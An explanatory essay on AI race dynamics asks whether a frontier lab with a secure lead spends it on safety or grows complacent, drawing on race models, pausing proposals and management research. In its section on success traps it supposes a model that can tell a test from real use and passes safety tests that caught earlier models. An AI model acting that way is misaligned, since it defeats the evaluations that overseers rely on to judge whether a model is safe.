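# Whether a secure lead makes a frontier AI company safer or complacent

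## What a lead at the AI frontier is, and how it can be spent

Frontier labs are companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability. In 2026 the main ones are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google (through Google DeepMind) and Meta. They compete for customers, researchers and computing power. Many of the people who build these models think they are dangerous. A capable model can help an attacker break into computer systems or design a pathogen, and future models may act in ways their makers cannot control. People who work on AI governance have long disagreed about how competition affects these dangers, and whether a company well ahead of its rivals would behave better.

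Suppose one lab's newest model is so good that every rival will need six months to match it. The lab could spend those months testing the model before selling it. It could work faster on the next model and extend its lead to eight months. It could raise its prices and take the profit. Or its managers and researchers could relax and stop worrying about what might go wrong. A real lab would probably do some mix of these.

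### Lead, sales and slack

A lab's lead is the time, in months, that its nearest rival would need to match its best model. A secure lead is one the lab does not expect to lose soon, even if it slows somewhat. Security therefore depends on what the lab believes as well as on how far ahead it is. A lab nine months ahead will behave like a lab under pressure if it thinks a rival is about to catch up, while a lab only three months ahead may feel safe if it thinks its rivals are stuck.

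What a lab can do with a lead depends on its slack, which is the money, staff, computing power or time it has beyond what it needs to hold its position. Richard Cyert and James March introduced the concept into the study of organisations in 1963. They defined slack as the difference between an organisation's resources and the "payments required to maintain the coalition" (quoted in Suzuki), the coalition being the people whose cooperation keeps the organisation going. At a frontier lab, those payments include salaries high enough to keep researchers, enough computing power to train competitive models and serve customers, and returns that investors will accept.

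Management researchers have never agreed on whether slack is good for an organisation. *The Importance of Slack for New Organizations Facing 'Tough' Environments* (Bradley et al., 2010) describes two schools of thought. One holds that slack makes a firm less efficient by letting it keep a poor strategy or structure. The other holds that slack helps people in the firm cooperate, funds experiments and cushions outside shocks. The data have supported both views. Researchers have partly reconciled the results by fitting a curve instead of a straight line, so that the effect of extra slack depends on how much the firm already has.

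Being ahead in capability, being ahead in sales and having money to spare are different things, though commentary on AI companies often treats them as one. Anthropic, for example, recently gained fast in sales without a lead in capability. ProPakistani reports that between Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024 and Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, no new Anthropic model took first place on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a common measure of capability that the research organisation Epoch AI compiles from the results of many standard tests. Yet Anthropic's revenue was growing about tenfold a year, against three- to fourfold at OpenAI, according to Todd (2026) in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*

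Anthropic's capability lead brought little obvious slack. *Anthropic's Financial Situation May Explain Why Dario Amodei Looks So Terrified* (Wilkins, 2026) reads the company's filings as showing that costs far outran revenue growth. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) finds $5.0 billion of short-term computing power in a single quarter, which Anthropic buys at a premium when demand exceeds its long-term capacity. A lab in that position has few idle machines to give its safety researchers. *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (Hutcheson, 2026) fairly counters that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on Anthropic's growth, but money that investors supply for expansion is slack only if the lab is free to spend it on something else. Meta, by contrast, has a large advertising business to pay for its AI work, but in spring 2026 its best model scored below those of OpenAI,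 Google and Anthropic.

### What a lab can do with a lead

Safety reinvestment means using slack for testing, safety research, security or delay that the lab would not otherwise have managed. Testing before release is meant to show what harm a model could do and whether its safeguards hold. Alignment research aims to make models reliably do what their makers intend. Security work protects a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, from theft. Monitoring tracks what models do once they are running, including inside the lab. Globaia reports that about 30,000 AI agents were working at the same time on Anthropic's main internal research platform in August 2026.

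A lab can also spend its lead by delaying, if it uses the time. In late 2026 Anthropic said it would wait 14 days after training each frontier-advancing model before using it for research on better models. Häggström (2026) quotes this offer in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* and finds it hopelessly small. The wait is a modest case of pacing, which means deliberately limiting how fast AI capability grows without stopping it. Burning the lead goes further, with a lab giving up months of its lead to do safety work before the next advance in capability. However, CA23 (2026), in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, expects Anthropic to have less than one month to burn.

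A lab's safety share is the fraction of its computing power, staff or budget that goes to safety. The figure depends on where the lab draws the blurred line between safety work and ordinary product development. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that labs publish how they divide their computing power. According to Globaia's account of those measurements, 6% of Anthropic's research and development computing went to safety in one week of July 2026. Anthropic classed work that helped safety and capabilities equally as capabilities work, so a looser rule would have produced a higher number. A high share does not show that a lab is reinvesting its lead in safety, because some of the work would happen anyway. A lab that must test a model to satisfy a regulator or a large customer has to run the tests whether it is ahead or behind.

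A lab that uses its slack for faster capability work extends its lead without improving safety. To outsiders this can look like diligence, because everyone is working hard and the models keep improving.

Complacency is a loss of effort, self-doubt or attention to danger that comes from feeling secure. Each can occur without the others, and some do more harm than others. Carelessness is the loss of attention, as when staff skip a check or leave a test system connected to the internet. Overconfidence is the loss of self-doubt. An overconfident lab may still run every test on its list, but nobody there expects a test to fail or knows what to do when one does. Slowness is the loss of effort. In most industries it hurts customers and shareholders, but at a frontier lab the harm depends on which work slows. If the lab takes longer to build a more dangerous model, the public may lose nothing and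 may gain time to prepare, whereas delays in fixing a security hole or investigating an incident do direct harm. So even if secure firms grow lazy, a secure AI lab would not necessarily be more dangerous.

### How large leads have been

GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, held the longest lead of recent years. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) estimates that it topped the capabilities index for roughly a year. The next longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months.

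Since then, the leading model has changed often. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* counts 17 changes between early 2024 and mid-2026, with a median time in the lead of about seven weeks. Globaia counts only the times the record passed from one lab to another, and finds 12 between March 2023 and November 2026. A lab sometimes overtakes its own model, so it can lead for longer than any one of its models does.

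The index also allows a comparison at a given moment. Its scale sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and only differences between models carry meaning. As a rough guide to what a difference is worth, Epoch AI noted at the index's launch that 5 points went with about a doubling in the length of task that a model could complete. To turn a gap into a lead, divide the points by the rival's pace:

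lead in months = gap in points ÷ points the rival gains per month

The pace of progress is uncertain. Epoch AI found that the frontier has risen 14 points a year since September 2024. More recent data suggest a faster rate. Epoch AI estimates that since January 2026 the best open-weight models, which anyone may download and run, have trailed the best closed ones by an average of 8 points and four months, which implies about 24 points a year. The table applies both rates to three gaps from 2026, assuming that the rival improves as fast as the frontier as a whole.

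| Leader and nearest rival lab's model | Gap in points | Lead at 14 points a year | Lead at 24 points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Pro over Gemini 3.1 Pro, April | 2.7 | 10 weeks | 6 weeks |
| Claude Fable 5 over GPT-5.5 Pro, June | 1 | 4 weeks | 2 weeks |
| GPT-6 Astra over Claude Fable 5.1, later in 2026 | 2 | 7 weeks | 4 weeks |

The first gap comes from Epoch AI's score table, the June gap from ProPakistani, and the last from Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. All are well under six months. When the whole field moves faster, a given gap in points represents less time, so a lab can keep its margin on the index while its lead in time shrinks.

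These scores are uncertain. Epoch AI's range for GPT-5.5 Pro in the spring ran from about 156 to 167 and its range for Gemini 3.1 Pro from 154 to 165, so either model could have been ahead. Epoch AI re-estimates every score as new results come in, and warns that developers can tune a model to do well on particular tests. Some tests are also becoming too easy to measure the strongest models well. According to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*, the evaluator METR could say only that an early Claude Mythos Preview handled tasks of at least 16 hours, with a range from 8.5 to 55 hours.

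The leader also changes with the task. Lee ranked GPT-6 Astra first overall and in mathematics, but three points behind Fable 5.1 in software engineering. By November Claude Fable 5.2 held the index record at 174, and Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, names the two models in that title as the top pair. The same month Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on a different set of professional tasks but judged it poor at software engineering. At the end of 2026 it is hard to name a single leader, let alone one that is comfortably ahead.

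### What public models hide

All of these comparisons use models that outsiders can test, but labs also have stronger models they haven't released. The comparisons understate the lead if the leader is holding back more progress than its rival, and overstate it if the rival is holding back more.

Both adjustments can be large enough to matter. In April 2026, Anthropic's best generally available model, Claude Opus 4.7, was about three points behind GPT-5.5 Pro on the index, but Anthropic had also given Claude Mythos Preview to selected partners only. Mythos Preview scored 83.1% on CyberGym, a test of hacking skill, compared with 81.8% for GPT-5.5. *How good is Mythos?* treats this comparison as evidence against a cyber lead of several months. On that evidence the two labs were close, though the public ranking put Anthropic clearly behind. Later that year, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and, within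 days, revealed that a more powerful, unreleased model had proved one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. Astra's two-point margin did not account for that model or anything Anthropic had not released.

Outsiders have seen much of the relevant evidence but have not been able to publish it. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models. METR tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could speed up other developers.

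Labs have begun to relax some of this secrecy. OpenAI published its record of pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training, and Kaplan (2026) responded by publishing Anthropic's in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Comparing the two records still does not show how many months ahead one company is. Kaplan notes that labs rarely share such data and that loss does not reflect the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, which teaches models to solve problems and write code.

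### Whether any lab has felt secure

GPT-4's year as the leading model is the most likely example of a secure lead, but OpenAI could not be sure in March 2023 that its rivals would take until the following year to catch up. A year-long lead is not secure if the lab expects every month to lose it.

The evidence from 2026 suggests that frontier AI companies feel insecure about their position. Axios describes executives and researchers who increasingly see a race that they cannot safely slow on their own. Zarkesh (2026), a former research manager at Anthropic, recalls in *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* how high the bar seemed to be there for any decision that might let the company fall behind. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has a reason other than profit for wanting to keep up. In a reply that Mowshowitz (2026) reprints in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, he argues that a company's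 example of responsible development influences the industry far more if the company is at the frontier. A lab that believes this will fear losing its place even if it has plenty of money.

Such accounts deserve some suspicion, because a lab that says it is under pressure from competitors has an excuse to move fast. Zarkesh also credits Anthropic with delaying its next frontier training run and moving a substantial number of capability researchers to safety work, which would be hard for a company in constant fear of being overtaken. Anthropic may have felt less threatened than its staff suggested, or it may have accepted the risk of falling behind.

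## The case that a secure lead pays for safety

If labs cut corners because they fear that a rival will overtake them, a lab without that fear should cut fewer. Decker (2026), in *Three Points About AI Safety*, gives a simple version of this view. An AI company can lower the risk of a disaster by spending more on monitoring during training, or by delaying whenever a situation looks risky. Both are costly. To afford them, Decker argues, a company needs a lead over at least the trailing companies, and some market power. If the leading companies stopped now, the trailing ones would catch up and companies would turn to riskier strategies. (Mechanize, an AI start-up, sponsored the post, though Decker says his views are independent of it.)

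Decker expects companies to take these steps mostly out of conviction. That condition is important because a lead allows a company to pay for safety but doesn't make it want to. People who hold this view therefore tend to have in mind a leading company whose managers already believe that AI is dangerous. Some hope only that such a company will make its own models safer, while others, including Amodei, hope that it will make everyone else's safer too.

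### A race in which safety costs speed

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, put the argument into mathematics. They wrote it for the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford University, about two years before the founding of OpenAI. In their model, several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is

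score = c − s

and the team with the highest score finishes first. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works as intended. With probability 1 − s it causes a disaster, which is worth 0 to every team. A success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to each of the others. Armstrong and his co-authors call e enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 does not mind who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

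Suppose that every team knows every other team's capability, and let Δ be the gap between the best team and the second best. The leader wants to be as safe as possible while still winning. If the second team concedes, the leader's AI works with probability s, which gives the second team s(1 − e). The second team could instead try to win by taking fewer precautions than the leader. Since it is Δ behind in capability, it would have to set its safety just below s − Δ, and winning at that level would be worth about s − Δ. It has no reason to try as long as

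s − Δ ≤ s(1 − e)

which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e. The leader picks the highest level of safety that meets this condition. Its safety is therefore Δ/e if the gap is smaller than e, and 1 if the gap is e or more.

For example, take an enmity of 0.5 and a leader that is 0.1 ahead. If the leader set its safety at 0.6, the second team could win with a safety level just under 0.5, which would be worth more to it than the 0.3 it would get by conceding. The leader has to cut its safety to 0.2, where the second team gets 0.1 whether it wins or concedes. The table gives the results for this lead and two larger ones, at this enmity and at the highest the model allows.

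| Gap between the top two teams | Leader's safety, enmity 0.5 | Chance of disaster, enmity 0.5 | Leader's safety, enmity 1 | Chance of disaster, enmity 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 80% | 0.1 | 90% |
| 0.3 | 0.6 | 40% | 0.3 | 70% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 0.5 | 50% |

At an enmity of 0.5, each extra 0.1 of lead raises safety by 0.2. A more careful leader is easier to beat, but its success is also better for the second team, so the lead has to offset only part of the disadvantage of the extra care. At an enmity of 1, the second team gets nothing from the leader's success, so each extra 0.1 of lead raises safety by only 0.1.

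Adding teams makes this race more dangerous, because the top two are likely to be closer in capability. If enmity is 0.5 and capabilities are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 0.5, the formula of Armstrong and colleagues gives a 67% chance of disaster with two teams and 83% with five. The formula is useful for the direction of the effects and the reason for them, but these percentages are not forecasts, because the units of capability and enmity don't correspond to anything that anyone has measured at a real lab.

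The result depends heavily on what the leader knows and wants. In the model, the leader knows exactly how likely a disaster is at each level of safety and how far behind the second team is. Its payoffs also lead it to choose as much safety as its lead allows, because a leader that is sure to win gains from every extra bit of safety and has no other use for its lead. Capability never changes in the model, so the leader cannot extend its lead, and there is no later race to prepare for.

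In the model, once the gap reaches e, a larger lead makes no difference, so a leader that is 0.9 ahead behaves just like one that is 0.5 ahead. But a real lab would find some use for the extra lead. The model gives a good reason to think that pressure from rivals can make a well-meaning leader cut corners. It gives much less reason to think that a leader without such pressure would be careful, because Armstrong and colleagues assumed this.

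### When the leader can see the gap

A lead adds less safety if the leader doesn't know it has one. Armstrong and colleagues also solved a version of their model in which each team knows only its own capability. A team with capability x then sets its safety at x/(en − e + 1), capped at 1, where n is the number of teams.

If two teams have capabilities of 0.6 and 0.1 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader can be completely safe when both know the gap. When neither knows it, the leader sets its safety at only 0.4, because the other team might be right behind. But if the capabilities are 0.6 and 0.5, knowing the gap lowers the leader's safety from 0.4 to 0.2, because it learns how close the race is.

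Armstrong and colleagues concluded that information mostly makes the race more dangerous, and that teams are safest when they don't know even their own capability. In a preliminary draft, *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Emery, Park and Trager (2022) trace much of this conclusion to one extreme assumption, that the team with the higher score always wins, however small its advantage. Under that assumption, rivals who know they are close will give up a lot of safety for a tiny gain in speed. Emery, Park and Trager instead let a higher score raise a team's chance of winning without guaranteeing it. They call the size of this effect decisiveness, which is effectively infinite in the earlier model.

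With this change, telling teams about each other can help or hurt. Teams that discover they are far apart compete less, while teams that discover they are close start cutting corners. The harm outweighs the benefit in a highly decisive race, but the benefit is larger in a less decisive one, where public knowledge is often safer than private knowledge. Emery and colleagues think AI development is probably less decisive, since a lab can make progress through more computing power or better algorithms, and the timing of advances depends partly on luck.

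That is encouraging for anyone who wants labs to publish their progress, but the danger remains for labs that are nearly tied. With only a few weeks between the top labs, better information could easily make a leader more nervous.

### Rivals that gamble

So far the trailing team has mattered only as a threat that limits the leader, but it can also cause a disaster itself. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, model this as a race between two states to use a risky technology. In each period a state can go ahead or wait until it understands the technology better. If it goes ahead, it can choose a more powerful version, which improves its odds of winning but raises the chance of a disaster that would hurt both states. Knowledge grows partly by chance, so the state that is behind may catch up.

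If the laggard is far behind, or only moderately hostile to the leader, it holds back, and the race is safer than a tie would be. If it is very hostile and close enough to have a real chance of winning, it cuts corners on safety, and the shared risk would fall if it caught up. Stafford and colleagues add that the laggard's risk-taking may push the leader to take more risks too. They doubt that Britain would sacrifice safety to beat the United States to a new weapon, but think Russia might.

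Between bitter rivals, danger can rise when one first pulls ahead and fall again only when the other has little hope of winning, which seriously complicates the view that a bigger lead is always better. A lab that trails by a few weeks is clearly still in the race. Whether it would take dangerous risks to catch up depends on how much its managers would hate to lose, and rival companies are presumably less hostile than enemy states. But companies may also distrust each other's precautions, and a lab that thinks the leader is careless has more reason to overtake it, because conceding seems more dangerous.

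Armstrong and colleagues assume that only the winner can cause a disaster. Emery and colleagues also count the losers' safety, and they find that risk rises as more of it depends on the losers. Teams that end up losing tend to be less capable and less careful, and each team is tempted to rely on the precautions of others. If the second- or third-best model can do serious harm, a leader that uses its whole lead to make its own model safer has dealt with only part of the risk.

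### Fewer rivals or more money

A lab's position can become more comfortable because its rivals drop out or because it gets richer. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) shows why these are different. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI that can do most of the intellectual work people can. In the paper's model, firms divide scarce resources between speed, which raises a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the chance that AGI leads to catastrophe but delays its arrival.

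If the industry has a fixed pool of resources, dividing it among more firms shifts more of it to speed. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to cause a catastrophe. This supports the view that competition crowds out safety, even when no firm is foolish or badly informed.

Giving every firm more resources always makes AGI arrive sooner, but whether it raises or lowers the chance of catastrophe depends on the size of the market. The effect reverses at a critical size, above which firms race even though they expect AGI to leave them worse off, and below which they expect to gain from reaching it. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues therefore find no single remedy. Mergers, controls on resources, binding commitments and a cautious public competitor can each improve matters, but only in some conditions.

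A large investment in a frontier lab is a poor test of what a secure lead would do, because the lab has more to spend but still faces rivals, who may have raised money too. Weaker competition could also make a lab careful, largely regardless of slack, because it would have more future profit to lose in a disaster. Economists have made this argument about banks.

### Burning the lead

These models describe how much safety work a lead allows, but give little guidance on when the leader should do it. In *Against SURA*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) sets out a plan for this. He would prefer a global pause in AI development, ideally for decades. If that fails, he thinks the companies that take alignment most seriously should agree on a pause among themselves. The pause would last as long as their joint lead over the best of the other companies. They would spend it on alignment research, then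 release a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, just before the next company could beat them to it. Alexander hopes that it would be aligned by then.

Alexander wants the companies to delay only at the last moment, because their own AI would then be close to superintelligence and could help with alignment research. A month of delay at that stage might achieve far more than a month today. A company that uses up its lead by delaying its models now may have none left when delay would be most useful. This is a good argument if advanced AI speeds up alignment research and the lab can trust its output, but it also gives a lab a respectable reason to postpone caution for years.

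Companies can share the lead in this plan. Alexander's two examples are a single company six months ahead of everyone else, and two companies with a joint lead of two months. Because a lead can be shared, the plan is less far-fetched than it might seem from the small gaps between the top labs. If every developer of the leading closed models joined a pause, they might have about four months, which is how far Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models trailed. If one refused, the others might have only weeks.

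Alexander calls the plan dangerous, and it requires more than a lead. The companies must believe in the danger, spend the lead when the time comes, and have alignment researchers good enough to make use of it. They must also judge their rivals accurately. If two companies with a two-month lead think the next company is a month closer than it is, they lose half of their research time. If they think it is a month further away than it is, that company finishes first.

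Much of the argument over the plan is about how a company gets the lead. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum cryptocurrency network, objects in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026) that in practice the plan means telling companies to accelerate because "we are the good guys". He sees little practical difference between this and openly trying to dominate. *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) reprints Alexander's answer that a mutual pause that includes governments comes first and a pause among the most safety-minded companies second. Alexander accepts that the companies may fail to agree.

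That answer does not fully meet the objection. If several labs each consider themselves the responsible one, each has a reason to speed up, and they may all go faster without any of them gaining a lead to use for safety. The model of Armstrong and colleagues takes the leader's advantage as given, but a real company has to win one. Buterin's point has less force against a company that is already ahead, because it could use its lead for safety without accelerating first.

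Alexander mainly argues against the demand that safety-minded companies stop at once, whatever others do, which he calls SURA ("Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness"). In *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident*, he estimates that removing any one company would slow AI by less than 10%, even if the company could keep its researchers and computing power out of use. He argues it is more likely that both would go to competitors, the leading project would speed up, and the most safety-conscious lab would lose its influence on policy.

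Others think Alexander has made the choice too stark. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, agrees that a global pause may well fail and that a fallback could then matter a great deal. But he doubts that reasonable calls for companies to stop would damage the fallback, and expects them to help on balance.

In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (2026), the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving proposes a conditional pause, in which a lab stops its frontier training runs, moves the staff to alignment and product work, and resumes training if other labs do not follow. A lab with a secure lead could more easily make such an offer, because it could lose some ground and still be in front. Irving also warns that it may be hard to get a company to promise a conditional pause, because it would have to act on ambiguous evidence about what its rivals are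 doing, which companies seldom do. A lab that waited until the last possible moment to use up its lead would have to make the same kind of judgement with much more at stake.

### The race to the top

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes a wider role for the leader in a "Race to the Top", where a company that behaves responsibly puts pressure on others to match it. Other companies can adopt the safety techniques it publishes, and its detailed accounts of risk help the public and governments oversee the whole industry. Its practices also help it recruit, which gives competitors a selfish reason to copy them.

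The recruiting example is the most concrete. When people join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to say so to the companies they turned down. He reports that after a few do, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. This is plausible, since labs compete hard for a small number of researchers. But it is the recollection of a chief executive whose company benefits from the story, and a company can be interested in a practice without adopting it.

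If the mechanism works, it partly addresses the worry about careless laggards, because a leader that raises the industry's standards makes its rivals' models safer as well as its own. Amodei adds that a company behind the leader still has some influence, though less than the leader. He distinguishes the race to the top from rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI.

Yet Amodei concedes that being ahead also accelerates the field. He calls this a real tension, which Anthropic has tried to manage for six years, at times by giving up revenue or much of its commercial lead. A leader could therefore improve every competitor's safety testing and still raise the overall risk, if its example sped up the development of dangerous models enough. Amodei believes Anthropic's record supports the strategy, but nobody can observe how fast or how carefully the other labs would have moved without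 it.

Better safety techniques may also do less good than they seem to. Stafford and colleagues find that when a technology becomes safer, competitors may respond by using more powerful and dangerous versions of it, which can cancel some or all of the benefit. Past a certain level of safety, further improvements do reduce the total risk. That level is higher when competitors are less hostile to each other, so a leader among them would have to share larger improvements to be sure of doing any good.

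The evidence that rivals copy a leader's safety practices is mixed. CA23, who thinks Anthropic's overall strategy is deeply flawed, still credits it with probably having improved some competitors' safety practices. But *Don't rely on a race to the top* notes that Meta published its safety framework, the document setting out how a lab will test for and handle dangerous capabilities, 17 months after Anthropic. Even GPT-4 did not stay in front that long, so a leader may well lose its lead before its slowest rival has copied it. A company that cares little about its reputation for safety, or that can attract researchers in other ways, has little reason to copy the leader at all. The post therefore also argues for "lifting up the floor" through rules that bind every developer.

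## The case that a secure lead breeds complacency

The argument that a lead lets a lab do more for safety assumes the lab will stay alert once its rivals stop threatening it. Economists have doubted this about companies in general since at least 1935, when John Hicks suggested that the best of all monopoly profits is a quiet life. A company without serious competitors can charge more, but its managers may prefer avoiding hard work and unpleasant decisions to earning the extra money.

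If the same is true of a frontier lab, one with a secure lead could fund a large safety team and run many tests without making anyone much safer. Managers would approve the budget and stop asking whether the tests were any good.

### Why effort slips without pressure

In the 1960s, economists usually measured the harm from monopoly by its effect on prices and output. They assumed that every firm, monopolist or not, ran as efficiently as it could. On that assumption the harm looked tiny, and one estimate put it at about 1/13 of 1% of US national income. Leibenstein (1966) argued in *Allocative Efficiency vs. "X-Efficiency"* that this left out a much larger loss. Firms often get far less out of their workers and machines than they could, a shortfall now known as X-inefficiency.

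Much of Leibenstein's evidence came from advisers whom the International Labour Organization sent to factories in Asia and Israel. They rearranged workshops and changed working methods, and costs often fell by more than 25% without new capital. He also cites two oil refineries in Egypt, less than half a mile apart. For many years, workers at one produced almost twice as much as workers at the other. Then new managers took over the worse refinery and quickly began to improve it with the same workforce.

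His explanation starts with employment contracts, which cannot specify how hard or how carefully someone should work, so a lot depends on habit, motivation and supervision. When competition is weak, people put in less effort, search less for better methods and monitor each other less closely. In return, they feel less pressure and get along better with their colleagues.

Safety work at a lab seems especially vulnerable to complacency. A researcher can run the tests a contract requires without being curious about an odd result. Telling another team that its model isn't ready can also damage a friendship. When some of the advisers returned to factories in India and Pakistan, they found that managers had gone back to the old methods. The managers already knew better ones, so ignorance can't fully explain the relapse. A lab could similarly abandon a procedure it adopted after an accident.

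Leibenstein admitted that his cases might not be typical. Few of them compare protected firms with firms under pressure, so they show that waste is common but not that weak competition causes it. Perelman (2011), in *Retrospectives*, describes a "firestorm of criticism" of his article, with the economist George Stigler at the forefront. One difficulty is that people who take things easy get something they value, so what looks like waste to an outsider may be a choice by people inside the firm. That hardly matters for safety, because a skipped check is equally dangerous either way, and the shortage of comparisons is a much more serious problem.

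### What protected managers did

Bertrand and Mullainathan (2003), in *Enjoying the Quiet Life?*, made such a comparison, though the threat they studied was hostile takeovers rather than competitors. In a hostile takeover, a buyer gains control of a company against its board's wishes and often replaces the managers. Between 1985 and 1991, 30 US states made this harder by passing laws that required a hostile buyer to wait three to five years before merging with the company or selling its assets, unless the board had agreed in advance. Many buyers relied on such sales to pay for the takeover.

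Each state's law applied to companies incorporated there, wherever their factories were. Two factories in New York could therefore face the same local economy while one belonged to a company incorporated in Delaware and the other to a company incorporated in California. When Delaware passed its law in 1988, only the Delaware company gained protection. Bertrand and Mullainathan made comparisons of this kind across the factories of about 1,000 manufacturing companies from 1976 to 1995.

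| Outcome | Change after a company gained protection |
|---|---|
| Production workers' wages | Up about 1% |
| White-collar wages | Up about 4% |
| Chance that a plant closes or is sold in a given year | Down about 2 percentage points, against an average of 9% |
| Chance that a plant is new to the company in a given year | Down about 2 percentage points, against an average of 6% to 7% |
| Productivity compared with other plants in the industry | Down just over one percentile |
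| Return on capital | Down about 0.8 percentage points, against an average of 21% |

These managers opened fewer plants and closed fewer, and their companies stayed about the same size. Economists had often assumed that managers left to themselves would expand their companies, but the only sign of this was extra hiring at head office. Bertrand and Mullainathan interpret this as a preference for a quiet life. Closing a plant means layoffs and perhaps a fight with a union, while opening one means finding a good project and upsetting the balance of power inside the company. Managers may also have raised wages to avoid conflict with workers. Productivity fell most two years or more after a law passed, which suggests that the effect takes time to build up.

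Other researchers have since questioned whether the laws protected anyone. Companies also had the poison pill, a plan to dilute a hostile buyer's stake by issuing shares to everyone else. Delaware's courts accepted the pill in 1985, three years before the state's takeover law, and a board can adopt one in a day. Karpoff and Wittry (2018), in *Institutional and Legal Context in Natural Experiments*, found that a law's effect depended on court decisions and on the defences a company already had, but they still found some effects after allowing for this. Baker (2025), in *State Antitakeover Provisions Don't Actually Do Much*, used newer statistical methods designed for laws that take effect at different times in different places, and found little sign of a consistent effect on companies.

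Baker mainly re-examined company-wide outcomes such as return on assets, capital spending and debt, so his results don't directly overturn the findings on wages and plant closures. Bertrand and Mullainathan also got similar results when they left out companies incorporated in Delaware. Even so, their study now supports the quiet life hypothesis much less than it seemed to in 2003.

Bertrand and Mullainathan's study also applies only loosely to AI labs, because it concerns managers' job security rather than a company's lead over its competitors. Impatient investors may be able to dismiss the chief executive of a lab with a secure lead, while a lab in a desperate race may have a founder whom nobody can remove. If Bertrand and Mullainathan are right about managers who feel safe in their jobs, managers who feel that their company's market position is safe may behave similarly, but the study did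 not test that.

### How success turns into habit

A lab can also become complacent while everyone in it works hard. Organisations learn largely by repeating what worked. *The Myopia of Learning* (Levinthal and March, 1993) explains that as people get better at one method, their results improve and they have less reason to try anything else. They can also lose the skills they would need to change. Management researchers call this the success trap.

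An organisation stays in the trap partly because managers associated with a successful method rise to powerful positions, so the people who would have to declare the method obsolete often owe their careers to it. Quick learning in one part of an organisation also reduces the pressure on other parts to learn. If a lab's engineers can patch each dangerous behaviour within hours of a user's complaint, the team that trains the models has little reason to find out where the behaviour came from.

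Slack can hide problems too. A factory with a large stock of half-finished parts can keep running when one stage of production fails, so managers may not notice the failure. Similarly, a lab with months to spare might absorb a botched test or a failed training run without anyone asking what went wrong. However, Levinthal and March point out that such buffers make it easier to diagnose a problem once someone has noticed it, because fewer things are changing at once. A lab with a comfortable lead may therefore be bad at spotting new problems, though good at investigating the ones it knows about.

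Audia, Locke and Smith (2000), in *The Paradox of Success*, tested whether success makes companies slow to change when they need to. Sticking with a proven strategy is usually sensible, so they studied a case where the old strategies stopped working, following US airlines and trucking companies over the ten years around deregulation. The more successful a company had been before deregulation, the more it stuck to its old strategy afterwards, and performance declined at the companies that stuck to their strategies.

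Company records could not show what the managers had been thinking, so Audia and colleagues also ran a laboratory experiment in which people made decisions in a simulated business whose environment suddenly changed. Past success again led people to persist, which again hurt their results. Successful participants were more satisfied with their performance and more confident in their strategy and their own ability. They also set higher goals and sought less information from critics. These differences helped explain why they failed to adapt.

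The higher goals distinguish this kind of complacency from laziness. The successful participants had become more ambitious, but they were using a strategy that no longer worked. A leading lab could do the same if a new model differed from earlier ones in a way that the lab's safety methods did not allow for. For example, a model that can tell a test from real use might pass every test that exposed faults in earlier models. The lab's staff would have good reason to trust those tests, since they had always worked before.

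But both studies measured performance in business, where a bad strategy soon shows up in the results. They also concern past success rather than a secure lead. A lab with a long record of success can still fear a rival, and it may then be overconfident about its methods without relaxing.

### Inside a leading lab

When a lab falls behind, its managers want to know what the winner did better. They question their own methods and perhaps replace the people responsible. Managers of a lab that keeps winning rarely do this. They may credit all its habits for its success, including some that did nothing and dangerous ones that have not yet caused an accident.

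Outsiders can partly make up for this, because the most capable model tends to attract the most attention from evaluators, journalists and regulators. But they depend on the lab for much of what they know, and their criticism only helps if managers take it seriously. The experiment by Audia and colleagues suggests that success makes people less likely to seek criticism.

Safety staff at a leading lab also have to argue against its record. Suppose a lab has released ten models without a disaster, and a researcher wants to delay the next release by a month because of a strange test result. Colleagues can reply that people raised similar worries before and nothing happened. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because even if every release had a 5% chance of causing a disaster, a lab would have about a 60% chance of getting through ten without one. But each uneventful release makes the next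 warning easier to dismiss, and staff may come to treat warning signs as routine, which sociologists call the normalization of deviance.

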